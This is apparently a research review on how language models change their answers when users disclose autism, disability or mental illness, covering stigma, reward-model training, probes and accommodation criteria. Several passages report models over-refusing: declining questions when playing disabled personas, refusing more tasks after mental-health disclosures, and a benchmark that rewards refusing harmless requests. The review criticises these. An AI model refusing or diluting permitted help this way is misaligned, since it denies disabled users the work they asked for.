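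In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders*, Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (August 2026) compared models with experts on whether they explain people through their diagnosis. They wrote descriptions of people with conditions such as autism, ADHD and dyslexia. Eighteen physicians and 17 psychologists each judged ten cases. Seven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged two versions of every case three times.

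The two versions tested whether framing would influence the decision. In some cases, one version put all the person's difficulties first, and in others, one version included a photo of the person looking unhappy. Neither change had a significant effect on the experts or the models, though the samples were small and the changes may have been too subtle.

The larger difference was between professions. On average, psychologists said 5.35 out of ten people needed long-term care, compared with 3.67 for physicians and 3.57 for the models. Yet physicians and psychologists gave similar ratings of how well the people functioned.

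The interviews suggest why. Polish rules define a limited ability to live independently in terms of "basic life needs". Most physicians took this to mean physical tasks such as getting out of bed, eating and dressing. Most psychologists also included emotional needs, relationships and communication. Most models gave definitions like the physicians'. Only two mentioned psychological or social needs, and mainly in terms of asking for basic things or staying safe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 included communication more broadly, but this didn't lead it to approve support more often.

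A medical framing can deprive people of support as well as exaggerate their incapacity. In an invented example, an autistic man can wash, dress and cook, but can't phone a doctor when he is ill or tell when someone is cheating him. A checklist of physical tasks would make him look independent, and he could lose support he relies on. The same checklist could make a wheelchair user who needs help dressing look incapable of running her own life.

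Wodziński and colleagues call the models' reading reductionist, but the Polish regulations refer to "an impairment of bodily function", which favours a physical reading. The cases also have no agreed correct answers, so the psychologists may have been too generous. Because every case described someone with a neurodevelopmental condition, the study can't show how adding a diagnosis would change a decision.

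The statistics also make the gap between models and psychologists look more certain than it is. The reported p-value of 0.003 fits an analysis that treats 42 sets of model answers as independent, although they come from only seven models.

The team also reports that lower ratings of functioning didn't go with more decisions to grant support, among either experts or models, and calls this inconsistent. However, the analysis seems to compare each rater's totals, so raters who differ in strictness could produce this result even if each one is consistent from case to case.

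The models sounded more modest than the experts, averaging 41 out of 45 on a questionnaire about willingness to admit mistakes, compared with 29 for the experts. But higher scores didn't go with more consistent decisions, so a model's humble tone isn't a reason to trust its judgement about someone's care.

Models can also miss a disorder because the person seems to be coping. In *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026) had models screen 555 interviews for depression, anxiety and PTSD, and compared the results with diagnoses from a standard clinical interview. Mentions of difficulty functioning made the models more likely to detect a disorder, and mentions of protective circumstances made them less likely. A model could therefore find it harder to recognise depression in someone who talks about a loving family.

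### Loaded words in medical notes

Medical records describe a patient's diagnosis in someone else's words, and those words can affect a model's decisions even when the diagnosis stays the same. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, May 2026) tested this with notes about four patients, who had sickle cell disease, obesity with knee pain, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia (a condition that causes widespread pain). Clinical experts wrote a neutral version of each note, and the team then replaced up to 21 phrases with three kinds of loaded language.

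| Kind of wording | Neutral | Loaded |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | "still has 10/10 pain" | "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" |
| Blame | "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" | "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" |
| Insult or stereotype | "based on his own research, he believes he may have fibromyalgia" | "based on a Google search, he has decided he has fibromyalgia" |

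Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose one of four treatment plans for each patient. The least active plan scored 0, the two middle plans scored 50 and the most active plan scored 100. For fibromyalgia, one middle plan offered a drug, the other offered completed forms for adjustments at work, and the most active plan offered both.

All nine models tended to choose less active plans after reading the loaded notes. A single loaded sentence shifted the decisions, and more shifted them further. Expressions of doubt had the largest effect on treatment. Fibromyalgia was the most affected condition, perhaps because no lab result can confirm the patient's account. Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 changed most and GLM-5.0 least. The wording had a far larger effect than the patient's name, age, gender or race.

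The study didn't include a neutral rewording as a control. But ordinary sensitivity to wording probably wouldn't shift all nine models in the same direction, or have a stronger effect with every few sentences added.

Some of the loaded phrases also change the facts. "Frequently" means more often than "sometimes", and a patient who "runs out early" might need a different prescription. A doctor could reasonably respond to some of these differences, even though the lab results and vital signs were identical. The word "insisting" is a cleaner test because it adds only the writer's disbelief.

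A lower score doesn't always mean worse care either. The highest-scoring plan for knee pain was both an MRI scan and a referral to a surgeon, which some patients wouldn't need. But when a patient asks for forms so that they can keep working, choosing a plan that leaves out the forms denies them support, much as a narrow reading of basic needs does.

These results don't measure the effect of the diagnosis itself, because the loaded and neutral notes always gave the same one. They also don't show that models treat people with fibromyalgia worse than people with cirrhosis, since the notes and treatment plans differed too. Huang and colleagues didn't test any psychiatric diagnoses.

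### Which psychiatric conditions fare worst?

In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025), language models gave the most consistently negative answers about people with alcohol dependence or schizophrenia. The researchers adapted a long-running American survey of attitudes to mental illness. They described people with symptoms of depression, schizophrenia or alcohol dependence, and a control group with only ordinary worries. They asked GPT-4o and four Llama models whether they would work closely with the person, live next door to them or have them marry into the family. They also asked how likely the person was to be violent.

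All five models were instructed to act as good therapists and avoid stigma, but GPT-4o still gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time overall and 43% of the time for questions about alcohol dependence. For Llama 3.1 405B, the figures were 75% and 79%. Four of the five models gave significantly more stigmatising answers about alcohol dependence and schizophrenia than about depression. No model answered that it would be willing to have the person with alcohol dependence marry into the family, and Llama 3.1 405B almost always answered that the person with schizophrenia was likely to be violent. No model gave a stigmatising answer about the people with ordinary worries.

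Chatbots don't have families, so it isn't clear what their answers about someone marrying into the family predict about a real conversation. The prediction of violence is more worrying, because a user could ask whether a new flatmate is likely to be violent and act on the answer.

Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*, looked at the reasons models gave as well as their answers. The researchers, who work at the online therapy company BetterHelp, added bipolar disorder, eating disorders, borderline personality disorder and psychosis, and tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-OSS 120B. In one case, a model answered that it would accept a woman with depression into the family because her condition was treatable, which implies that it might reject someone whose condition wasn't.

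Eating disorders, bipolar disorder, alcohol dependence and schizophrenia attracted the most stigmatising remarks. Assumptions of danger appeared mostly for schizophrenia and alcohol dependence. For eating disorders and bipolar disorder, the most common fault was pathologising. That category is doubtful here, because the descriptions were written to match those disorders, and recognising symptoms of an eating disorder isn't necessarily pathologising. Psychosis ranked near the bottom, although it is the main feature of schizophrenia. This suggests that the ranking depends heavily on how each person was described.

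More tellingly, Sankar and colleagues found many remarks that treated ordinary worries as signs of mental illness. The description mentions occasional sadness, trouble sleeping and family arguments, but says the person is otherwise getting along well. The remarks became less common, but didn't disappear, when the instructions no longer told the model to act as a therapist. Some of the questions invited such remarks, including one that asked how likely the person was to have a mental illness.

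Claude Opus 4.5 did best on this description, with 18 stigmatising remarks compared with 40 to 58 for the other models. But it also labelled the remarks. Although its labels closely matched those of human experts on a sample of 100, it may have labelled its own reasoning more leniently.

Neither study tests disclosure directly, because the descriptions list symptoms without naming the diagnosis. Researchers could test it by keeping the person's behaviour the same and changing only the named condition.

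In a study reported by SafetyNews in July 2026, models continued 51 short scenarios in which a character was healthy or had a health condition, such as HIV or a mental health condition. The models were 13 to 17 times as likely to write a negative story when the character had a condition as when he was healthy. In one such story, roommates didn't welcome him. Among 399 people given the same scenarios, the ratio was as high as 23. Part of the effect may come from storytelling, since readers expect a detail like HIV to matter to the plot. The published ratios don't show how common the negative stories were.

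According to the review *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions*, models often use phrases such as "a person with depression" but are much less consistent about addiction. They frequently write "addict" or "alcoholic", especially when the user has used the word first. These words aren't always disrespectful, because many members of Alcoholics Anonymous call themselves alcoholics. They are harder to excuse when a nurse asks for help with a patient's notes, which another model may read next.

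## Why do models react this way?

Nobody knows for certain why a disclosure changes a model's answers. Researchers have proposed several causes, and more than one may contribute. For disability, most of the evidence comes from comparing answers, which can show that an explanation is consistent with the answers but not that it is correct. Studies of models' internal workings, or of how models change during training, mostly concern race, gender and age.

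| Possible cause | What we should see if it's right |
|---|---|
| Models learn associations from text | Answers change in line with the stereotype of that particular condition |
| Models give users what they seem to want | Differences grow when training rewards the answers people prefer |
| Safety training treats a diagnosis as a sign of vulnerability | Refusals and referrals rise, mainly after mental health disclosures |
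| Models confuse accessible format with simpler content | Screen reader users lose equations, but wheelchair users don't |
| Training text contains few disabled experts | Expert-level answers lose the most, whatever the disability |

### Associations learned from text

Language models learn by predicting words in huge amounts of text, so they pick up which words tend to appear together. If "autistic" often appears near words about danger or illness, that association could influence an answer about after-work drinks.

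Brandsen and colleagues (2024), in *Prevalence of bias against neurodivergence-related terms in artificial intelligence language models*, measured such links in 11 encoders, which are models that turn a word or sentence into a list of numbers. They used the Word Embedding Association Test, which checks how similar these lists are. For a single word, the calculation is:

association = average similarity to negative words − average similarity to positive words

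Suppose "autistic" has an average similarity of 0.35 to the negative words and 0.25 to the positive ones. Its association is the difference, 0.10. If the figures for "left-handed" are 0.27 and 0.30, its association is −0.03, so "autistic" is more negative.

The team tested terms for autism, ADHD, schizophrenia and OCD against words for danger, disease and badness, and found generally strong negative associations. Words about autism were even negatively associated with honesty, which many people consider an autistic strength. Many sentences, such as "I have autism" and "I have epilepsy", had stronger negative associations than "I am a bank robber".

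That comparison may not be as bad as it sounds. Epilepsy is a medical condition, so text about it will contain many words about disease, whatever the writer thinks of people who have it.

*Artificial Intelligence in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, a review, lists the encoders as mostly small models for comparing sentences, plus GPT-2 and an OpenAI model, so they also weren't the chatbots people use now. It reports especially high bias in tests about slurs, violence and obsessiveness. The advice that Wohn and colleagues collected matches this bias only in part. Disclosing autism made models favour familiar choices, as would be expected from a link with obsessiveness, but it made most of them less likely to recommend a confrontation and hardly affected their advice about honesty. Across the individual dilemmas, the effect of disclosing autism also matched the effect of the stereotyped trait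 only weakly.

According to *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025), tests that prompt a model predict its behaviour better than tests of its word representations. The 2024 results are therefore good evidence that older models had learned these associations, but weak evidence that the associations cause the advice chatbots give today.

More recent signs come only from models' behaviour. In *Assessing AI-Generated Autism Information for Healthcare Use* (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot used mainly medical language in 57% to 71% of their answers about autism, and mainly neurodiversity-affirming language in at most 2%. Medical language is less surprising in health information than in advice about drinks. *Beyond Keywords* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on identifying ableism towards autistic people and found that the models tended to rely on keywords, while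 human annotators considered the speaker and the context. If a model also relies on keywords when giving advice, the word "autistic" alone could change its recommendation.

### Guessing who is asking

A model could also use a disclosure to guess other things about a user, then adapt its answer to the guess. In *Who's Asking?*, Panda, Hari and colleagues (2025) gave the AccessEval questions to eight open-weight models from 2024 and early 2025. They asked each model to guess the writer's gender, income, education, location and cultural background. For each trait, the model could choose between two options, such as low or high income, or decline to guess.

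Mentioning a disability often made the models guess that the user had a lower income. Qwen 2.5 72B guessed low income in fewer than 5% of its answers to neutral questions, but in 17.6% when the question mentioned a learning disorder. Llama 3.2 3B guessed low income 93% of the time when the question mentioned a mobility impairment. Guesses about education barely changed, since the models nearly always chose high education. This is evidence against the idea that models simplify technical explanations because they assume disabled users are less educated.

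The gender guesses are harder to interpret. Qwen 2.5 3B always guessed that the writer was male, whether or not the question mentioned a disability, while Qwen 2.5 72B did so less than 10% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B guessed male in 15% of its answers when the question mentioned sensory and cognitive disorders. Some AccessEval questions come from parents, so the model may have guessed that a mother was asking about her child.

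Panda and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to disability cues, but two large models are too few to establish an effect of size. On average, the two largest models guessed on 82% of neutral questions and 90% of disability questions, while the smaller models' rates barely changed. Most of that increase came from Llama 3.3 70B, and some of the most extreme income guesses came from a model with only 3 billion parameters.

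The study also told the models to guess, so it can't show whether they make the same assumptions when someone just asks a question.

### Looking inside the models

Researchers can look for such assumptions with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something about the user from a model's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the activity contains this information, but not that the model uses it.

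A probe can also score well by picking up on the wording of users' messages. In 2024, Chen and colleagues trained probes on Llama 2 Chat 13B that identified users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with scores of 0.91 to 0.98. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that a classifier using only the wording of the messages did almost as well. The high scores therefore can't establish that the model had formed a representation of its user, though they don't rule it out.

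Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, avoided much of this problem by training their probes only on introductions, such as "Hello I am a 16-year-old", including some that gave no personal details. They then applied the probes to conversations about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits. Stereotypical topics changed the probes' predictions in all three models tested, especially for gender and race. For some groups this happened even when users had stated a different identity at the start, as when a user who had said he was a man discussed clothing design. The introductions don't link clothing design to women, so that link probably came from the model.

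In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) tested whether this kind of internal signal affects answers. They wrote pairs of conversations that differed only in cues such as a Kwanzaa celebration or playground games, then asked five models for film recommendations. The more a cue changed the internal activity, the more the recommendations tended to change, with correlations of up to 0.87. In three of the models, they also removed the part of the activity that differed between the paired conversations. This reduced the effect of some cues, which is much stronger evidence of causation than a correlation.

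None of these studies tested the effect of disclosing a disability. Researchers could test this using the internal pattern that Fuentes and Mueller found for a user's apparent expertise. If "I use a wheelchair" shifts that pattern in the same direction as "I'm new to physics", the model is probably treating the wheelchair user as a beginner.

### Playing a disabled person

The best-known evidence that a model can link disability with incapacity comes from role play. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) told models to take on one of 19 identities and answer questions from 24 datasets, on subjects such as mathematics, law and medicine. The June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5 scored 33% lower on average as "a physically-disabled person" than as "an able-bodied person". On high school world history, it scored 64% lower as "a physically-disabled person" than as "a human".

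In 58% of the disabled character's errors, the model declined to answer, for example by saying that the disability prevented it from doing the mathematics. But when the researchers asked the model directly whether disabled people are worse at mathematics, it rejected the idea.

The instructions partly encouraged the model to do badly when it played a disabled person, since one of them told it to mirror the character's "knowledge and abilities". The model did about as badly when it played "a religious person", so the problem wasn't confined to disability. Playing a disabled person is also different from answering a disabled user. Gupta and colleagues couldn't tell whether the refusals came from the original training text, later training or filters added afterwards.

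GPT-4 Turbo was the least biased of the four models, although 42% of the identities still lowered its score on at least one dataset. It's unclear whether models from 2026 still fail like this. The closest later evidence is more encouraging. In Wohn's audit, disclosing autism didn't make any of the six models significantly more likely to tell users to give up on a calculus problem. But that audit tested autism rather than physical disability, and it asked the models for advice rather than a solution.

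### What training rewards

After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a second model, called a reward model, scores them. The reward model has learned from people's choices between answers, so its scores are a proxy for what users like. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

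This could teach a model to treat disabled users differently without anyone intending it. Suppose a reward model gave these scores to two answers for the tired worker:

| Answer | No disclosure | "I am autistic" |
|---|---|---|
| "Join them for a drink." | 8 | 6 |
| "Go home and rest." | 6 | 8 |

A common training method compares answers only within a column, so the model would learn to tell one worker to go out and the other to go home. If every score in the autism column fell by a point, it would learn the same thing.

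Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, found this effect for race and gender. They first trained a small Qwen3 model on 10,000 examples that didn't mention people. They then used ordinary reinforcement learning on pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a person was Black or White, or female or male, which shouldn't have mattered to the answer in any of the pairs.

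The answers became more helpful overall but less alike within each pair. Three judge models found more differences in substance, tone and assumed capability, and more unnecessary comments about identity. The reward model had come to give higher scores to answers written for the group named in the prompt, which rewarded tailoring answers to race or gender.

This is the most direct evidence that training can widen such differences, but it comes from one small model and one reward model. The starting model was unusually neutral and not very helpful, so a normal chatbot might already have larger differences before this stage of training.

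Other studies suggest that the problem isn't limited to one reward model. According to Demir and colleagues, *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models changed their preferences when a sentence such as "I am a woman" came before otherwise identical answers. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven reward models on questions about nine kinds of identity, including disability. Some models preferred stereotyped answers, but the biases varied between models. The main results combine all nine kinds of identity, so they don't show how much disability contributed.

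For disability, the evidence that models give users what they seem to want still comes only from their behaviour, and it is mixed. Disclosing autism made models more likely to give the tired worker the permission to stay home that he or she hints at wanting, but it made no difference for the worker with the calculus problem, who hints at wanting to give up.

Training could also push a model too far in the other direction. Bombieri and colleagues use the term "overcompensation" for cases where efforts to avoid negative bias lead to unrealistically positive portrayals. This could explain the gushing praise in some hiring conversations, but it fits their own results less well, because the models' posts about disability contained less joy than their posts by "a person".

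### A diagnosis as a warning sign

Yildirim suggests that models refuse more tasks after a mental health disclosure because they treat it as a sign of vulnerability, but the evidence for this is entirely behavioural. Performance fell less after a physical disability disclosure, but some of that difference could be chance.

A model might also refuse because it treats the user as a threat to others rather than as someone who needs protection. Yildirim notes that people have long associated mental illness with danger and that language models can reproduce that stigma.

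Researchers could test these explanations by varying who a task might hurt. If a model treats the user as vulnerable, it should become more cautious about tasks that could hurt only the user, such as planning a long fast. If it treats the user as dangerous, it should become more cautious about tasks that could hurt someone else, such as finding a neighbour's work schedule. To find out whether safety training is responsible, researchers would also need to compare a model before and after that training. Yildirim tested only finished models.

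### Format, content and missing experts

Upadhyay and colleagues offer three hypotheses for the thinner technical answers. Models may have learned to confuse accessible formatting with simpler content, they may remove notation as a shortcut to simplifying an answer, and they may have seen few examples of disabled people discussing technical subjects at an expert level. The team didn't examine training text, reward models or the models' internal activity.

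One of their examples fits the confusion over format. A user asks about the Higgs boson, the particle associated with the field that gives other particles mass. The model normally gives the equations and explains how the masses arise, but when the user says they are blind and use a screen reader, it drops nearly all of the formal content and describes an "invisible medium" and a "ripple".

The averages suggest that models respond to a disclosure in more than one way. In physics, answers with and without a disclosure stayed fairly similar in meaning (0.85 on a scale where 1 is identical) even though most of the notation disappeared, as we'd expect if models were mainly removing symbols. In mathematics the similarity was only 0.75, so the explanations probably changed too. However, two answers to the same question written without a disclosure would also score below 1, and we don't know by how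 much.

Comparing disabilities could help show whether models leave out equations because they confuse format with content or because their training text includes few disabled experts. If they confuse format with content, answers should lose more equations after "I have visual impairment" than after "I use a wheelchair for mobility", since only the first gives a reason to change the format. If the cause is a lack of disabled experts in the training text, answers should lose about as many equations after either disclosure, and the effect should be largest for graduate-level questions. The audit included both disclosures and five levels of difficulty, so its data could provide a first test.

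For a stronger test, researchers could train one copy of an open model on technical conversations in which some users mention a disability and get full answers, and another copy on the same conversations with the disclosures removed. If only the first copy stopped simplifying its answers to users who disclose a disability, a lack of such examples in the original training data would be a plausible cause. The result wouldn't prove it, because new examples can correct a behavior that began for some other reason.

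## When is a different answer an accommodation, and when is it a bias?

A changed answer is an accommodation if it removes a barrier the person faces and still gives them what they asked for. It is a bias if it rests on a guess about people with the same condition, or if it gives the person less than they asked for. Knowing why a model changed its answer wouldn't settle which it is, and disabled users themselves often disagree.

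### What autistic adults thought of the cautious advice

Wohn and colleagues followed their audit with interviews of 11 autistic adults in the United States, aged 22 to 65. Two never used chatbots, and three used them several times a day. The interviewer, who is also autistic, showed each participant three charts of how disclosing autism had shifted the models' advice. Each participant also read three pairs of answers to the same question, with and without the disclosure.

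In one example, the model discouraged an autistic user from asking somebody out. One participant was furious and said such advice could have really negative effects, while another thought it made sense in that situation. Participants also disagreed about the model's cautious advice more generally. One said, "it's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." Another welcomed the caution because they would rather not be pushed into something that ends in burnout. Some found it helpful in one scenario and paternalistic in another.

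Wohn and colleagues call this tension the safety–opportunity paradox, though it is an ordinary trade-off. A tired person who spends the night at home avoids some strain but misses a chance to get to know their colleagues. The problem is that the model makes this choice for the user, and its answer doesn't mention the trade-off.

Most participants said they would still disclose their autism when asking for advice about other people, and some of the harshest critics saw value in doing so. One decided during the interview to tell ChatGPT about their autism as soon as it was over. The only participant who said they wouldn't disclose worried that it might change how the model phrased its answers. Several would rather describe a relevant trait than give the label.

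Participants liked the answers given after a disclosure partly because they were more specific and gave them things to do, though some found the same answers clinical. So a user can want a disclosure to change the answer and still object to how it changes. The researchers picked the examples by hand, so these reactions are better evidence of what people value than of how often real answers would please them.

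### Why a considerate explanation doesn't make the advice good

Several participants viewed the model more favourably after reading its explanations. One had assumed from a chart that the model was condescending, but decided this judgement was too harsh after reading an explanation about the autistic person's comfort.

That is weak evidence that the advice was good. The models in the audit gave their reasons only after choosing, so something else may have determined the choice. A model could probably give an equally considerate reason for going out. Researchers could test this by showing people a well-written reason for each option and checking whether their approval depends on the reason or the advice.

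The explanation about comfort also holds only if the person would be uncomfortable, which is what's in doubt. A reason that sounds sensible in one answer can still be a poor basis for advising most autistic users to stay home. The charts revealed that pattern, which can't be seen in a single explanation.

Explanations are still useful because they can expose a wrong assumption. If a model recommends staying home and gives the noise in bars as the reason, a user who likes loud bars knows to ignore the advice.

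### How the same answer can fail people

Avoiding bias in the simplest way, by giving everyone the same answer whatever they disclose, would still leave the wheelchair user in Taheri's study with the suggestion to take a walk. Standard answers also serve some disabled people much better than others.

Dash, Bangera and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Left Behind?*, asked 17 models 35 general questions, such as how workplaces can become more accessible to people with disabilities. A judge model, GPT-4.1, checked which of nine kinds of disability each answer covered. The table averages the results over all the models, which date from 2024 and early 2025.

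| Kind of disability | Answers that covered it (%) |
|---|---|
| Vision | 84 |
| Mobility | 81 |
| Hearing | 74 |
| Sensory and cognitive, including autism and ADHD | 56 |
| Learning | 55 |
| Neurological | 51 |
| Mental health and behavioural | 43 |
| Genetic and developmental | 26 |
| Speech | 24 |

The average answer covered about five of the nine disability categories. The best model, GPT-4.1, covered just under six, though it had also drafted the questions and judged the answers. The level of detail was even more uneven. GPT-4.1 reached the highest level on vision in 34% of its answers, but never on mental health. When Dash and colleagues told four small models to cover all nine categories where relevant, coverage rose by less than half a category per answer.

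An answer can be good without naming nine kinds of disability, and these answers were limited to roughly 400 words. Still, someone with a speech impairment who asks how to make meetings more accessible will probably read little about speech unless they mention their impairment. If mentioning it changes the answer, the disclosure has filled a gap in the standard answer. This is a problem for any audit that treats the answer without a disclosure as the correct one.

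### Can models tell when a difference matters?

Difference awareness is a model's ability to recognise when it should treat groups differently. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) tested it with eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The right answer singles out one group in half of each set and treats the groups the same in the other half.

In one question, two men arrive at a lawyer's office, one with a new briefcase and one in a wheelchair. The task is to decide which man it would be more harmful to assume couldn't understand the discussion. The intended answer is the man in the wheelchair, because assuming this about him repeats a stereotype about disabled people.

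The test has two scores:

difference awareness = correct answers where a difference matters ÷ all questions where a difference matters

contextual awareness = correct answers where a difference matters ÷ (those correct answers + answers that single out a group where no difference matters)

Suppose a model picks the right group in 600 of the 1,000 questions where a difference matters, and wrongly singles out a group in 200 of the 1,000 where it doesn't. It scores 0.6 on the first measure and 600 ÷ (600 + 200), or 0.75, on the second. A model that singled out a group every time could score 1 on the first measure, but at most 0.5 on the second.

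Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests but seldom exceeded 0.75 on either of the new measures, difference awareness and contextual awareness. More capable models scored higher on contextual awareness but not on difference awareness. The older tests may contribute to this, since 32 of the 37 fairness benchmarks the team reviewed are based on treating groups the same.

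Newer models have the same weakness. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, on four of the question sets. On questions like the one about the lawyer's office, GPT-5.6-Luna picked the right group in 17% of the cases where a difference mattered. When it first had to decide whether group membership was relevant, the figure rose to 42%.

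That extra step can also make a model treat group membership as relevant when it isn't. On questions about which groups should get help entering an occupation, GPT-5.6-Luna labeled group membership relevant 97% of the time, although it was relevant in only half the questions. Its overall accuracy fell from 60% to 52%. The models had to answer with a single letter, so they might do better if they could reason before answering.

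Neither study reports disability separately, and some of the intended answers depend on contested values, such as support for affirmative action. The two scores would still work well for testing how models respond to disclosures. A test could mix questions where a disability should change the answer, such as how a blind person can read equations, with questions where it shouldn't, such as how compound interest works.

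### Does knowing more about a user make advice safer?

Advice that is safe for most people can be dangerous for someone in different circumstances. *Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 14,000 scenarios about subjects such as health, money and relationships. Each scenario came with and without details such as the user's age, job, health and emotional state. Adding the details raised the average safety rating from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5.

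Some of that gain comes from the scoring, because one of the three criteria was how well the answer fitted the user's circumstances, and an answer written without knowing them could hardly score well on it. *CASTLE* (2026) similarly found higher safety scores in all 15 risk areas when models had information about a student, with the largest gains from emotional and educational details.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then had a judge model rate the safety of the same answers with and without a description of the person asking. The answers scored about 5 out of 7 without the description, but about 3 when it showed a highly vulnerable user, who might be chronically ill, in debt and isolated.

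When the prompts included up to five facts about such a user, the new answers scored almost 4, so disclosure helped but didn't close the gap. No experts checked the judge's ratings, and a judge given the information that someone is vulnerable may mark an answer down for that reason alone. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) also rates answers for particular users, and its instructions explicitly let the judge take off a point for high vulnerability.

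A safety test can reward discrimination. In *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?*, Kim and colleagues (2025) paired requests with users for whom they considered an answer harmful, and counted a refusal as the safe response. Some pairs are convincing, such as a user with depression who asks how much of a sleeping drug would be dangerous. But in another, the model is supposed to refuse to help a user with depression buy the ingredients for a margarita.

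To check that models were still helpful, In and colleagues paired the same requests with general user profiles, such as a healthy man with no criminal record. They did not test harmless requests from users with a listed condition, such as someone with depression who wants help buying a train ticket. A model could therefore get a perfect score by refusing everyone with a listed condition and helping everyone else.

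*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) offers a better principle, that risk depends on how a person's attributes interact with the situation, not on the attributes alone. For example, depression matters a great deal to the question about the sleeping drug but hardly at all to the one about the train ticket.

### Four questions about a changed answer

None of these studies provides a complete test for telling accommodation from bias, but together they suggest four questions. The questions are a synthesis, and nobody has checked how often people using them would agree with each other.

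1. Does the change serve the goal the person stated?
2. Does it rest on a need they expressed, or on one that reliably follows from the condition?
3. Does the answer keep the same standard?
4. Can the person see the change and reverse it?

Wohn and colleagues conclude that a disclosure should inform an answer only when it helps users do what they are trying to do. Someone in immediate danger is an exception, because their safety can matter more than their request.

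A deaf person can't rely on spoken announcements, so advice about a station should mention the screens. A diagnosis makes other needs likely but not certain. Many people with spinal muscular atrophy can't stand, for example, but some with milder forms can walk. The model can ask, or make its advice conditional: "If you can't stand for long, book a seat in advance."

The third question rules out simplifying content when nobody asked for it. The fourth draws on principles for consent that Wohn and colleagues apply to chatbots, including that people should know how a system uses their information and be able to take it back. Pupils, patients and job applicants usually can't do either when someone else describes them to a model, so the second question needs a stricter answer for them.

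### A blind user asks for a derivation

A user mentions being blind and using a screen reader, and asks for the derivation of a formula. The answer should contain every step, because the user asked for the derivation. The screen reader is a good reason to change the format, for example by writing "the square root of the whole expression 3i minus 2i" so that the listener knows where the root ends.

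That would be an accommodation. The answer about options pricing in Upadhyay's audit was a bias. It left out the derivation, although the user had already asked for the mathematics. It passes the fourth question because it offered to add the mathematics, which let the user see the change and reverse it, but that doesn't make up for failing the first and third.

### An autistic user considers after-work drinks

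The tired worker has expressed only a need for rest. They haven't said that they dislike bars or find their colleagues difficult, and neither follows reliably from being autistic. So the word "autistic" alone shouldn't reverse the recommendation, though it often did in the audit.

If noisy evenings exhaust autistic people more often than others, advice to rest would be right more often for autistic users. That is a fair reason to mention noise, but a poor reason to decide for the user. One person Wohn and colleagues interviewed said of such advice, "It takes a statistic and smears it across everybody." The user knows whether bars exhaust them and can say so if asked.

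A good answer could give the advice any tired worker would get, then add, "If noise is part of what wears you out, you could go for half an hour or suggest lunch next week." An autistic user who loves bars can ignore that sentence. If the worker had said they wanted to make friends at work, the answer should help them go.

One cautious answer does little harm. But an assistant that remembers the disclosure could tell a tired user every Friday to stay home, and the user might never learn that it tells other tired people to go out.

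### A user with bipolar disorder asks about shift work

If a user with bipolar disorder asks how to decide whether to accept a better-paid job with rotating night shifts, the diagnosis should change the answer. Losing sleep can trigger a manic episode in some people with bipolar disorder, and clinicians commonly advise them to keep regular hours. A standard answer about pay and family life could leave out the most serious risk.

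The better answer would still compare the pay and hours, because the user asked for help with a decision. It would also explain the risk to sleep and ask how the user has coped with night work or lost sleep before. It might suggest asking the employer for fixed shifts and asking their prescriber when to take their medication. Referring the user to the prescriber has a specific purpose, unlike a general recommendation to see a therapist.

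Telling the user to turn the job down would go too far, since people differ in how much lost sleep affects them. Suggesting a less demanding career would be worse, because nothing in the question gives reason to doubt their ability. If the same user only wants to calculate overtime pay for a night shift, the model should just do the calculation.

A manager might also ask this question when deciding whether to put an employee with bipolar disorder on night shifts. The risk to sleep is the same, but the employee can't see the answer or correct it, and may have worked nights for years without trouble. The model should tell the manager to ask the employee what they need before changing the rota.

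## What reduces stereotyping without making the model ignore the disclosure?

Written instructions have reduced stereotyping in most experiments, and preference training has done the same in two small models. But few of these experiments checked whether the models still adapted their answers in useful ways after a disclosure. Remedies that give users more control, such as editable memory, remain almost untested.

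### Telling GPT-4 about disability justice

Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment, reported in *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*. They asked GPT-4, which newer models have long since replaced, to rank two versions of a CV for a student research job at a large American software company. The CV belonged to one of the researchers, a disabled computer science student who had already passed a recruiter's first screening for that job.

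One version of the CV had four extra disability-related items: a leadership award, a scholarship, a place on a discussion panel and membership of a student organisation. The CVs were otherwise identical, so this was the stronger application, but GPT-4 ranked it first in only 15 of 60 trials. In one explanation, GPT-4 described the research of the candidate with cerebral palsy as narrower and centred on AI for cerebral palsy, although both CVs listed the same research.

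The team then made a custom version of GPT-4 with OpenAI's no-code tool and instructed it to avoid ableist bias, support diversity and follow the principles of disability justice, an activist framework that links disability rights to other struggles against discrimination. The researchers call this training, but it did not change the model itself.

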